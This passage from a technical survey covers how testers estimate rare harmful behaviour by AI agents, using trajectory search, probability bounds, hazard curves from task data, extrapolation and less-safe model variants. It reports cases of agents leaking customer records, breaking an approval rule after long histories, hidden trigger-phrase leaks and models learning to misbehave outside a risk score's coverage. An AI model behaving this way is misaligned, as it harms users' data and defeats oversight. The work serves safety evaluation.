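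For most of the models, the search used about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary runs. But the experiments compared it only with one run at temperature 0, so they do not show that it finds more unsafe behavior than random sampling using the same number of tokens. If 12% of a model's runs on some task really were unsafe, 20 random runs would have a 92% chance of including at least one unsafe run.

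### What the safety score leaves out

In the experiments, the score was the fraction of explored trajectories that the judge labelled safe. BOA explores dangerous-looking branches more thoroughly, which tends to make an agent look less safe than it is. If an unsafe branch has 1% of the probability but receives half of the search effort, the score could be near 0.5. But BOA also counts malformed tool calls as safe, which makes weak models look safer, although Llama-3.1-8B benefited most from this rule and still had the lowest score.

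BOA also treats each tool result as fixed once the agent makes the call. If leaks depend on a rare result, such as the corrupted mailing list, the search will either miss the leaks or greatly overestimate their probability, depending on which list the test environment returns.

Even the score as defined is hard to convert into a trajectory rate, because it divides by the probability of the trajectories within the budget, which may be a tiny part of the total probability. If a model always chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, its most likely 1,000-token trajectory has a probability of $0.9^{1000}$, or about $10^{-46}$. A search that listed a million trajectories would cover at most about $10^{-40}$ of the total.

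More compute would not fix this, because the budget excludes most of the trajectories the model would produce. $L_n$ is the chance that two independent runs begin with the same $n$ tokens, which is $0.82^n$ in the example. Most of that chance comes from unusually likely trajectories. With $\beta$ at 1 in 1,000, the budget covers only trajectories with at most 45 of the less likely tokens, but a typical run has about 100. More than $10^{78}$ trajectories meet the budget, but their combined probability is only about 1 in 10 billion, so an agent could get a perfect score and still do harm in nearly every real run.

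Real models are often more predictable than this, especially with the settings in these experiments, which discard unlikely tokens before each draw. But Lin and colleagues do not report how much of the total probability their searches covered, and without that figure nobody can infer a trajectory rate from the scores.

### Lower bounds that are certain

A tester can avoid the problem of normalisation by using the raw sum of the probabilities of the harmful outputs found. Nazeri and colleagues do this for answers to a single prompt. Their program repeatedly extends the most promising partial answer. It ranks partial answers by their probability and by how closely the model's internal activations resemble those in known harmful answers. A judge then checks each new piece of text. If the text is already harmful, the program adds its probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch.

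The total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm. No run can follow two branches, so no probability is counted twice, and unexplored branches can only add to the total. A poor ranking wastes computation but does not invalidate the bound. The bound does require that a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever follows. A completed data leak meets this condition because later messages cannot undo it.

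In one test, Llama-3.2-3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and any answer that named one of three chemicals counted as harmful. With a budget of 1,000 tokens at temperature 1, random sampling found no such answers. The search proved that their probability was at least about 4 in 10 million. In Phi-4, the search found an improbable token, "IAA", that was still among the model's ten most likely choices and led to harmful answers. A developer could use such examples to retrain the model.

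The search gives no upper bound on the probability of harm, so Nazeri and colleagues compute one from random samples using the Clopper–Pearson interval. In the Llama-3.2-3B test, this upper bound was 5.2%, more than 100,000 times the lower bound from the search, and the true probability could lie anywhere between the two. Across their tests, whenever sampling found no harm, the upper bound was between about 4% and 28%, because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 11 to 95 answers.

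The lower bound can also be far too low to be useful. In two tests of Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1, between 2.5% and 10% of the sampled answers were harmful. The search's lower bounds for the same prompts ranged from about 8 in $10^9$ to 5 in $10^{16}$. These bounds are correct, but a company that relied on them would think a common harm was extremely rare.

Lower bounds from search come close to the true probability when a few outputs account for most of the harm, as with memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures how likely a model is to reproduce a passage from its training data with only small changes. It uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely partial texts at each token, here 20, and drops the rest. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*,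 this gave a lower bound of about 1% on the probability that Llama 2 7B would reproduce the text. That was 89.4% of the estimate from 10,000 random samples, and it took about as much compute as 20 samples. An agent that might paste a particular password into an email would be a similar case. A leak of customer records is harder to search for because the agent can word the email in countless ways.

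### Accounting for the unexplored part

A search can also give an upper bound if it keeps track of what it has not resolved. Let $V$ be the total probability of the outputs it has found to be harmful, $C$ the total for outputs it has confirmed as safe, and $U$ the rest, so that $V+C+U=1$. The probability of harm $p$ then satisfies

$$V\;\le\;p\;\le\;V+U.$$

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) build a program on this inequality. The program always extends the most likely unresolved text, and they prove that no other order resolves everything above a given probability with fewer model evaluations. In their toy example, a model responds to a request to list files by writing a computer command. After eight evaluations, the program has confirmed safe commands with a total probability of 0.58 and found one that deletes files, with a probability of 0.09. The remaining 0.33 is unresolved,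 so the probability of a harmful command is between 0.09 and 0.42.

Its main tests covered five open models and prompts that pushed them towards leaking email addresses, writing insecure code or producing toxic text. Email addresses are short and the models had few plausible candidates, so on average no more than 4.3% of the probability remained unresolved after 15 to 26 evaluations. In the toxicity test, which capped answers at 32 tokens, between 22% and 39% remained unresolved, depending on the model.

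On toxicity, the program proved a risk above 10% for 7.6 times as many prompts as a method that draws random answers and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. The program also used less than a quarter as many evaluations. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of the search by Nazeri and colleagues, and it identified fewer risky prompts than the program for the same budget. However, if 95% confidence is enough, an ordinary statistical test can establish a risk well above 10% from a few dozen samples.

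Sampling does better than search for upper bounds. BEAVER used about 560 evaluations per toxicity prompt on Qwen3-4B and left 22% of the probability unresolved. The same number of evaluations would produce 17 complete sampled answers, and if all were harmless, the 95% upper limit on the probability of harm would be 16%. Ten times as many harmless samples would reduce that limit about tenfold. In a separate test of the search on the same model, seven times as many evaluations reduced the unresolved probability only from 22% to 18%.

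Safe behaviour can be particularly hard to confirm. In an experiment with models that reason before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues looked at 301 cases in which one model's reasoning reached a decision to refuse a toxic request. The program could certify the answer as safe, meaning at most a 10% risk, in only one case. A refusal can be worded in many ways, each too unlikely for the program to reach.

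More predictable sampling greatly reduces the unresolved part. When the software used a temperature of 0.7 and discarded unlikely tokens, as BOA's tests of the Qwen2.5 models did, the unresolved part for Qwen3-4B fell to 3.6% on toxicity and 1.1% on insecure code. These figures still cover only 32-token outputs. If a model had ten plausible ways to continue every 32 tokens, it would have about $10^{31}$ ways to write 1,000 tokens.

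### Harmful reachability over eight tokens

Searching only the first few tokens takes less compute. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, by Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), reports that models typically choose from a limited number of tokens at each step, and restricts the search tree to those tokens. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, use the same restriction to measure what they call harmful reachability. At each step they keep the most likely tokens until these cover 99% of the probability, up to a maximum of two. They stop after eight tokens, which leaves at most 256 beginnings, and another model judges each one. Harmful reachability is the total probability of the beginnings judged harmful.

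They applied it to 100 harmful requests that none of four models answered harmfully at temperature 0. Average reachability was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B, a difference that testing at temperature 0 had not shown. They also checked the measure against 100 random answers to each of 540 reworded requests. Its rank correlation with the actual rate of harmful answers was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model, so the measure helps identify which prompts are riskier.

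This measure does not bound the actual rate in either direction, because a model may agree to help and then refuse, or begin with a warning and then give the instructions. If two tokens cover 99% of the probability at each step, the tree contains at least $0.99^8$, or 92%, of the total probability. If they cover only 90%, it contains 43%. Kapoor and colleagues rightly treat the missing part as unknown, but their measure excludes it. Eight tokens are also less than a tenth of a typical tool call by the office agent.

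### Searching one decision at a time

Searching a complete 10,000-token office task would be infeasible, but the company could search a single decision within it. It could take a real history in which the agent has attached customer records to a draft email, and search the ways the agent might fill in the recipient field, since an address is only a few tokens long. If the outside addresses it finds have a total probability of 2%, and the agent always sends the email once it has filled in the field, the company has proved that this history leads to a leak at least 2% of the time.

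To estimate a lower limit on the trajectory rate, the company could pick one tool call, say the 60th, and repeat the search on histories from many of the agent's own runs. It would then average the results, counting zero for runs that never reach that call. This works because the trajectory rate is at least as high as the chance of a leak at any one call. None of these studies tried this, but the short searches for email addresses suggest it is feasible.

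The company should use such a search to prove that a leak can happen and to put a lower bound on its probability. If the search finds no outside address, that result is evidence only about the histories it searched. The company would usually still need many complete runs to argue that leaks are rare across all its tasks.

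## Extrapolating to longer trajectories, rarer harms and larger deployments

A company often has to judge an agent on less evidence than it needs. It may have tested the office agent on tasks of ten tool calls and now want to give it tasks of a thousand. It may have tested 1,000 tasks and expect a million, or the leak may be too rare to show up in any test it can practically run. It then has to extrapolate by fitting a trend to the data it has and assuming that the trend continues. Each kind of extrapolation relies on a different trend, and evidence for one trend doesn't support the others. Extrapolating in length depends on how risk builds up within a run, extrapolating in number of uses depends on how risk varies between tasks, and extrapolating in rarity depends on how the harm responds to changes in the model.

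### Half-lives and falling hazards

Most of the evidence on length comes from METR, an organisation that tests how well AI agents do long tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave people and agents 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity and related fields. For each agent, they fitted a curve of its success rate against the time a person needs for the task. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which this curve falls to 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone.

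Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, read these results as survival curves. In medicine, a survival curve gives the share of patients still alive after each length of time. Here it gives the share of attempts that have not yet failed. The simplest such curve has a constant hazard, so the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human work, however far it has got. Its success rate on a task of length $t$ is then

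$$S(t)=2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$ is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A constant hazard then predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's own estimate was 15.

Ord judged, without a formal comparison, that this curve fitted about as well as METR's, which has one more parameter. One possible explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, failing any one of them can end the attempt, and agents seldom recover from mistakes.

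Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change:

$$S(t)=\exp\left[-(t/s)^{k}\right].$$

Here $s$ sets the scale. The cumulative hazard, the total risk built up by time $t$, grows as $t^k$. The hazard is constant if $k$ is 1, falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. This convinced Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

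The choice of curve matters a great deal away from the 50% point. If an agent with a one-hour horizon attempts a ten-hour task, its chance of success is 0.1% under a constant hazard and 6% under a Weibull curve with $k=0.6$. The choice also matters for short tasks. Ord notes that the task length an agent can handle with 99% reliability is 20 times shorter under the Weibull fit than under METR's curve. The data don't show whether the Weibull or METR curve is better, since each fitted better for seven of the fourteen models that Hamilton compared. Estimating a harm with a probability of 1 in 10,000 requires extrapolating even further into the tail.

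### What a success curve cannot show

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that these curves do not show whether the hazard falls within a task. METR's fitted curve has the form

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Take $\beta=1$. Suppose that every task has its own constant hazard $\lambda$, and that these hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/h$. The average success rate on tasks of length $t$ is then

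$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,h e^{-\lambda h}\,d\lambda=\frac{h}{h+t}=\frac{1}{1+t/h},$$

which is exactly METR's curve. The hazard calculated from the pooled curve is $1/(h+t)$, which falls with length even though no task's hazard ever changes. A milder version of this effect made the office agent seem to grow more careful when one task in 10,000 had a corrupted mailing list. Ord had raised the possibility in a footnote in 2025.

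The general result uses a model in which task $i$, of length $t_i$, succeeds with probability

$$p_i=\exp\left[-Z_i\,(t_i/s)^{k}\right],$$

where $Z_i$ is the task's own difficulty and has nothing to do with its length. Zhao proves that a curve with slope $\beta$ can come from any $k$ that is at least $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.8, the same curve is compatible with a hazard that falls within each task ($k=0.8$), one that stays constant and one that rises steeply ($k=2$). Adding more tasks would make the curve more precise without ruling out any of these.

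Running each task more than once does help. Two independent runs of task $i$ both succeed with probability $p_i^2$, which doubles the exponent. Lengthening the task by a factor of $2^{1/k}$ would also double it. On average over tasks of length $t$, therefore,

$$\Pr(\text{two runs both succeed})=S\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right).$$

Succeeding twice on a 30-minute task is as likely as succeeding once on a 60-minute task under a constant hazard, or once on a 42-minute task if $k$ is 2. An agent with a one-hour horizon and $\beta=1$ succeeds in 67% of single runs on 30-minute tasks. It would succeed twice in a row on 50% of them under a constant hazard and on 59% if $k$ is 2. The more often runs of the same task agree, the more the tasks must differ in difficulty. Mixing tasks that differ more flattens the pooled curve more, so the curve for any one task must be steeper than the pooled one.

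METR's runs agree often. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also reanalysed the data, and Zhao cites their finding that all runs had the same outcome for 83% of combinations of model and task, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Zhao estimated $1/k$ for each model from two public releases. No model had a 95% interval entirely above 1, so there is no evidence of a falling hazard. Some of the strongest models had intervals entirely below 1, which indicates a rising one:

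| Runs and tasks used | Strongest models with a rising hazard, 170-task release | Same, 228-task release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks where people's times were measured | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The second row is there because runs launched together may share a fault, such as a broken server. A shared fault would make their outcomes more alike for reasons unrelated to the task and push the estimate towards a rising hazard.

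The third row is worrying because the newer release depends heavily on guesses about how long people would take. METR (2026) reported measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, then get steadily harder. The results also depend more on statistical choices as agents solve most of the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities of this kind are getting harder to measure.

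Interpreting even a firm estimate of $k$ requires assuming that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. Otherwise, a $k$ above 1 could just mean that difficulty grows faster than the time humans need. Zhao states that this assumption cannot be tested with METR's data, which never include the same task at two lengths. An experiment could test it by cutting a long task off at several points and running each version repeatedly.

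### Counting steps instead of minutes

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measures task length by building tasks with a set number of dependent steps, instead of using human time. It analysed 10,664 trajectories from nine models on four kinds of task, such as keeping account balances and following a hidden chain with a search tool. If the hazard is constant, an agent completes a task of $H$ steps with probability $r^H$, where $r$ is its reliability per step. This geometric curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

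However, it was compared only with a straight line and a sudden threshold, not with a Weibull curve, so the result does not rule out a hazard that changes gradually. Average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long trajectories to 0.44 in the last third, which suggests that the hazard rises.

Mittal's projections also illustrate the problem of mixing. They give 42% success over 8 steps and 24% over 100, based on the geometric law and an average reliability of 0.61 per step. Applying the law directly to that average gives only about 2% over 8 steps ($0.61^8$). The published figures presumably average separate curves for easy and hard combinations, and such an average declines much more slowly than a single geometric curve.

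Testers can detect a wrong curve by checking it against longer tasks that they left out of the fit. On the hidden-chain task, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run of 2 or 4 steps and in 87% of runs of 8 steps. A constant hazard fitted to the 8-step result predicts 76% success at 16 steps, but the measured rate was 13%. A tester who had stopped at 8 steps would have had little reason to expect such a large drop. Each published rate appears to be based on only 15 runs, but chance is still unlikely to explain the gap between the predicted and measured rates.

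### Failing a task is different from doing harm

All these curves describe failure to complete a task, so a half-life for task success cannot be used as an estimate of the hazard of a leak. The office agent could get stuck in the customer database without causing harm, or finish its task after sending the records to a stranger. As in ScopeBench, a low rate of harm may also reflect limited ability, so an agent that becomes better at long tasks might leak more often.

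Testers can measure the hazard of a particular behaviour directly if their logs record when it first happened. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for agents that can end an episode early by making a claim. Its regression gives each step its own baseline hazard, so testers don't have to choose the shape of the hazard curve in advance. But the episodes stop at step 20, so the regression has no baseline hazard for later steps, and testers have to assume a shape to extrapolate to them.

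Few studies could supply such data for harm. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 102 evaluations of agent safety and found that none reported everything needed to estimate how the hazards develop. Seventy-nine of them counted running out of steps as failure.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares harm after short and long histories. The researchers gave agents a safety rule, such as asking for approval before deleting any email, and later asked them to resume the task. They ran 103 scenarios five times each. GPT-5.5 completed the task while breaking the rule in 1.0% of runs with a short history, and in 12.4% with a long history of harmless conversation in between. When the user restated the rule after the long history, the rate returned to 1.0%.

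The length of the history therefore matters here mainly because the agent stops applying an old instruction. A company that repeated its rules before each task might see almost none of this increase. The study measured only two lengths of history, so it shows that risk can grow but doesn't provide a curve to extrapolate. The effect also varied between models, and the rate for Qwen-3.6 rose only from 5.8% to 9.5%.

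### From ten steps to a thousand

Suppose the office agent leaks in 1 of 10,000 ten-step trajectories, and the company wants the rate for 1,000-step ones. If the cumulative hazard grows as length to the power $k$, and $R_{10}$ is the rate at ten steps, then

$$R_T=1-(1-R_{10})^{(T/10)^k}.$$

| How cumulative hazard grows | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length to the power 0.6 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.16% |
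| In proportion to length (constant hazard) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Length to the power 1.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 320 | 9.5% |

The same short test is compatible with rates that differ by a factor of sixty. The low power is the typical value from the Weibull fits, and 1.5 is close to Zhao's estimate for the median model in the larger METR release. Neither number comes from data on harm, so the company has no good reason to prefer any of the three rows.

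The company could check its curve at 100 steps before relying on it at 1,000. In 10,000 100-step runs, it should expect about 4, 10 or 32 leaks, depending on which row is correct. The number of leaks would clearly distinguish the bottom row from the other two, but the top two could easily be confused.

Extrapolating from short runs to long ones also saves less testing than it seems to. With a constant hazard, 100,000 runs of ten steps and 1,000 runs of a thousand steps both use a million steps and produce about ten leaks, but the long runs measure the rate the company wants without fitting a curve. If the hazard rises during a run, the long runs also find far more leaks. Long tasks are harder to build and judge, but a tester who has suitable ones should usually run those instead.

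A higher step limit is different again, because agents stop when they finish. Bouke models harm and completion as competing endings. If the hazard of harm is $e$ and the chance of finishing is $s$ at every step, the probability of harm within $K$ steps is

$$\frac{e}{e+s}\left[1-(1-e-s)^K\right].$$

Suppose the hazard of a leak is 1 in 100,000 per call and the agent has a 1% chance of finishing after each call. Raising the limit a hundredfold, from 10 calls to 1,000, increases the leak rate only about tenfold, from about 1 in 10,500 to 1 in 1,000. Raising it further changes almost nothing. But an agent that can't finish its task keeps accumulating risk until it stops for some other reason. Bouke adds that an agent may behave differently if it knows its limit. If so, hazards measured under a 10-call limit don't carry over to a 1,000-call limit, even for the first 10 calls.

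### From a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

If a company knows its trajectory rate, it can predict the number of leaks in a larger deployment by multiplying that rate by the number of trajectories. But a small test may miss the few tasks that cause most of the leaks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for predicting how risky the riskiest inputs in a large deployment will be.

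They start with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This carries information even when no sampled response was harmful, since a prompt with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is closer to trouble than one with a probability of 1 in a billion. They convert each probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the tail of such a score approaches a simple form. If $\Pr(\psi>x)$ is the fraction of prompts that score above $x$, then for large $x$

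$$\ln \Pr(\psi>x)\approx ax+b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the one-in-$n$ prompt of a larger deployment.

The line means that $-\ln p$ for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the one-in-100 prompt produces the behaviour with a probability of 1 in a million, and the one-in-1,000 prompt with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two-thirds. Another tenfold step gives −2.7, or about 1 in 460, and the next gives −1.8, or about 1 in 60. A deployment of 100,000 prompts should therefore include one that produces the behaviour about once in 60 tries, a far higher rate than for any prompt in the test.

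The main experiments used 100,000 automatically written requests for instructions for making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 requests and predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. With 900 test requests and 90,000 deployed ones, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time.

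Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because it can be calculated in a single pass through the model. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also forecast how often different system prompts would make a model choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. They acknowledge that such answers may not reflect behaviour in open-ended use.

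The deployments were at most about a thousand times as large as their test sets, and nobody has checked whether the line holds for billions of prompts. In a separate experiment on choosing which model to use for writing attacks, the forecasts tended to be somewhat too high, and the overestimate tended to grow as they extrapolated further.

### When the riskiest inputs are missing from the test

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) breaks the error of this forecast into three parts. The first is noise, because the highest few scores vary from sample to sample. The second comes from the shape of the tail, since the forecast is too low if scores near the top grow faster than the line and too high if they grow more slowly. The third arises when the deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. The line then describes only the common kinds, and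 the forecast can be far too low.

The corrupted mailing list, which affects 1 task in 10,000, would cause this error. A test of 1,000 tasks would probably miss it, but a deployment of 100,000 would include about ten affected tasks, nearly all of which would leak.

Large errors also occur on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took conversations with a toxicity label from a public collection and scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment had only eight times as many prompts as the test set.

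They propose training the model so that its risks become easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error to about a third. But training against a risk score can make the score less informative, because the model may learn to misbehave in parts of its output that the score doesn't cover. They checked for this in a password-guarding task where the score covered only the first token of the reply. The original 4-billion-parameter model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 longer samples, while the trained model leaked it in none.

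A tester can check a forecast by fitting the line to a random part of the test set and predicting the maximum in the rest. Angell and colleagues did something similar with their estimates for single requests and got reliable forecasts, but their deployment set was little more than twice the size of their evaluation set. This kind of split can reveal a curved tail, but not a kind of task that the whole test set lacks or a change in what users ask for. To detect those, the company has to write its forecast down and score it against what happens after release, as OpenAI did with its simulated deployments. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* recommends proper scoring rules, under which nobody can expect a better score by reporting something other than their honest estimate.

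### Measuring a harm where it is common

Developers often have a less safe version of the same model, on which rare harms are common. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use such a version to estimate the rate in the safer one. They took Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a copy from which someone had removed the internal direction associated with refusing. Before each token, they mix the two models' logits, the raw scores that determine the token probabilities:

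$$\text{mixed logits}=\alpha\times\text{original}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{less safe}.$$

The mixture is the less safe model at $\alpha=0$ and the original model at $\alpha=1$. The estimate comes from measuring how often the mixtures comply with a harmful request, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of that rate wherever the rate is below 50%, and extending the line to $\alpha=1$. If the mixtures comply 10% of the time at $\alpha=0.6$, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, the estimate for the original is 1 in 100,000.

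The method avoids the huge weights that importance sampling produces for long outputs, but its accuracy depends on the line staying straight.

Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100 and tested whether their method could identify the ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method separated these from the rest as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many samples, and better than importance sampling did. Ranking prompts this way is useful for finding those that need attention, but the test measures only whether the ranking is correct, so estimates that were a hundred times too low for every prompt would have received the same score.

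They caution that the method needs a second model in which the behaviour is more common, and that the straight line is an observation that may not hold elsewhere. They suggest the same procedure would work for any pass/fail test, including one with several turns, but did not try it.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested a successor against actual rates. They take a model from before and after training that made a failure rarer, and reverse the training's change to the token probabilities, often going well beyond the earlier model. In one example, the code should compare two secret tokens in constant time, and the failure is a plain equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret.

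Their method takes both the height and the slope of the line from a single batch of outputs. The failure rate $P(\alpha)$ is the sum of the probabilities $p_\alpha(y)$ of all failing outputs $y$, where $\alpha$ now measures how far they push the model. Differentiating that sum and dividing by $P(\alpha)$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\ln P(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d}{d\alpha}\ln p_\alpha(y)\;\middle|\;y\text{ is a failure}\right].$$

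The slope is therefore the rate at which each failure becomes more likely, averaged over the failures in the batch. Calculating it requires only the two models' token probabilities.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. Each batch had 1,024 labelled outputs, plus a larger set of unlabelled ones used to choose where to measure. This is much stronger evidence than a ranking test, though some of the direct counts included as few as five failures. All the results come from one 8-billion-parameter model writing short pieces of code.

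One estimate was about five times too high and another about eight times too low. In the second case, the strengthened model seldom made the same kind of mistake as the real one. Reichherzer and colleagues also calculate an importance-sampling estimate from each batch as a cross-check, because that method does not require the line to be straight. A large gap between the two estimates is a sign that at least one may be wrong. But both were too low in the case of the eightfold error, so the two estimates can also be wrong in the same direction.

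A tester can also check the line's prediction at an intermediate value of $\alpha$. In the example above, the line predicts a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at $\alpha=0.9$, so about 100,000 samples there should produce ten failures. Seeing ten failures in the original model would take ten times as many samples. If the tester finds one failure, or a hundred, the actual failure rate has already departed from the line at $\alpha=0.9$.

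For the office agent, a less safe version is most useful for studying leaks that safety training suppresses, such as sending records to someone who asks for them improperly. It may not help with honest mistakes. If the agent leaks records because a mailing list is corrupted, a version that never refuses might leak them just as rarely. The measured rates would then be equally low all along the path, and the tester would still have to count rare events.

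## When a trajectory rate can be bounded from above

Suppose the company tests the office agent on tasks of up to 100 tool calls and never sees a leak. An agent that never leaks would produce this result, but so would one that behaves identically for 100 calls and then emails the customer table to a stranger at call 101. Any method that calculates an upper bound from the test results must therefore give both agents the same number. The second agent leaks on every task longer than 100 calls, so the only bound for those tasks that is correct for both agents is 100%.

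An agent that leaks data only when an incoming email contains a certain phrase will pass if no test email contains it. If 300,000 test runs produce no leaks, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the leak rate, provided that future tasks come from the same distribution as the tests. Under that assumption, a phrase that the tests missed is probably too rare to matter much. The limit no longer applies if an outsider learns the phrase and starts sending it regularly.

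*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result about agents learning from rewards that may be wrong. For any such world, the proof constructs another in which the agent observes the same rewards but good and bad states are swapped, so an agent that does well in one world does badly in the other. Without some assumption about how rewards can go wrong, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

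An upper bound on a trajectory rate therefore needs an assumption about untested situations. Existing proposals assume that every step is safe enough, that a program can measure the risk while the agent works, or that the agent stays close to previously measured behaviour.

### A limit on every step

Let $\lambda(h)$ be the chance that the office agent leaks at its next call after a clean prefix $h$. Suppose this chance is at most $e$ after every clean prefix the agent can reach. The step hazard at any call is an average of $\lambda(h)$ over such prefixes, so it is also at most $e$. The exact formula for the trajectory rate then gives

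$$R\;\le\;1-(1-e)^T\;\le\;Te.$$

If $e$ is 1 in 100,000 and the agent makes 100 calls, the bound is again 1 in 1,000. But it now holds for any mix of tasks and users, including users trying to cause a leak, as long as no user can bring the agent to a prefix where the limit fails.

Sampling cannot establish this assumption. If a tester tries 300,000 prefixes and sees no leak, the average hazard is probably below 1 in 100,000, but there could still be one prefix in a million after which the agent always leaks. The average is enough to calculate the rate for the runs the prefixes were sampled from, but a new kind of customer or an attacker can make the rare prefix common.

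The bound can also be correct but too loose to be useful. In the corrupted mailing list example, the worst hazard is 10% per call, so the bound over 100 calls is 99.997%, although only 1 task in 10,000 leaks. When the agent sometimes records a wrong address, the worst hazard is 1% and the bound is 63%, while the true rate is 3.5%. Tightening the bound requires showing that the agent seldom reaches the dangerous prefixes, which again requires knowing what its tasks will be.

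### A certificate for several turns

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to calculate a bound of this kind for conversations with an attacker. The attacker reads the conversation so far before choosing each message, but can only change a few characters of a fixed reference message. If $p$ is the lowest chance of a safe turn from any safe state, the chance of $k$ safe turns in a row is at least $p^k$. At $p=0.95$, this guarantees only about a 60% chance that ten turns are all safe, and about 8% for fifty. No better bound is possible without further assumptions, because the chance is exactly $p^k$ when every turn is independent and equally risky.

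Their further assumption is that conversations fall into clusters, which they call modes. They turn each conversation history into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and group similar histories. Each cluster $j$ has a lowest chance $\rho_j$ that the next turn is safe and stays in the cluster. Each possible move from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$ has its own lowest chance of being safe, $\rho_{ij}$. If the clusters do not overlap, the theorem is

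$$\Pr(k\text{ safe turns})\;\ge\;\min_{\text{routes}}\;\prod_{j}\rho_j^{\,n_j}\prod_{\text{moves}}\rho_{ij},$$

where a route is a sequence of clusters and $n_j$ is the number of turns spent inside cluster $j$. Because the formula takes the worst route, it beats $p^k$ only if a conversation cannot easily reach the riskiest cluster and stay there.

Liu and colleagues tested six models with 150 harmful requests. They made small edits to the requests and also used an attack that starts with harmless questions and leads up to the harmful request. The table gives the chance that every turn stays safe.

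| Model | Certified, 5 turns | Observed under gradual attack, 5 turns | Certified, 10 turns | Observed under gradual attack, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
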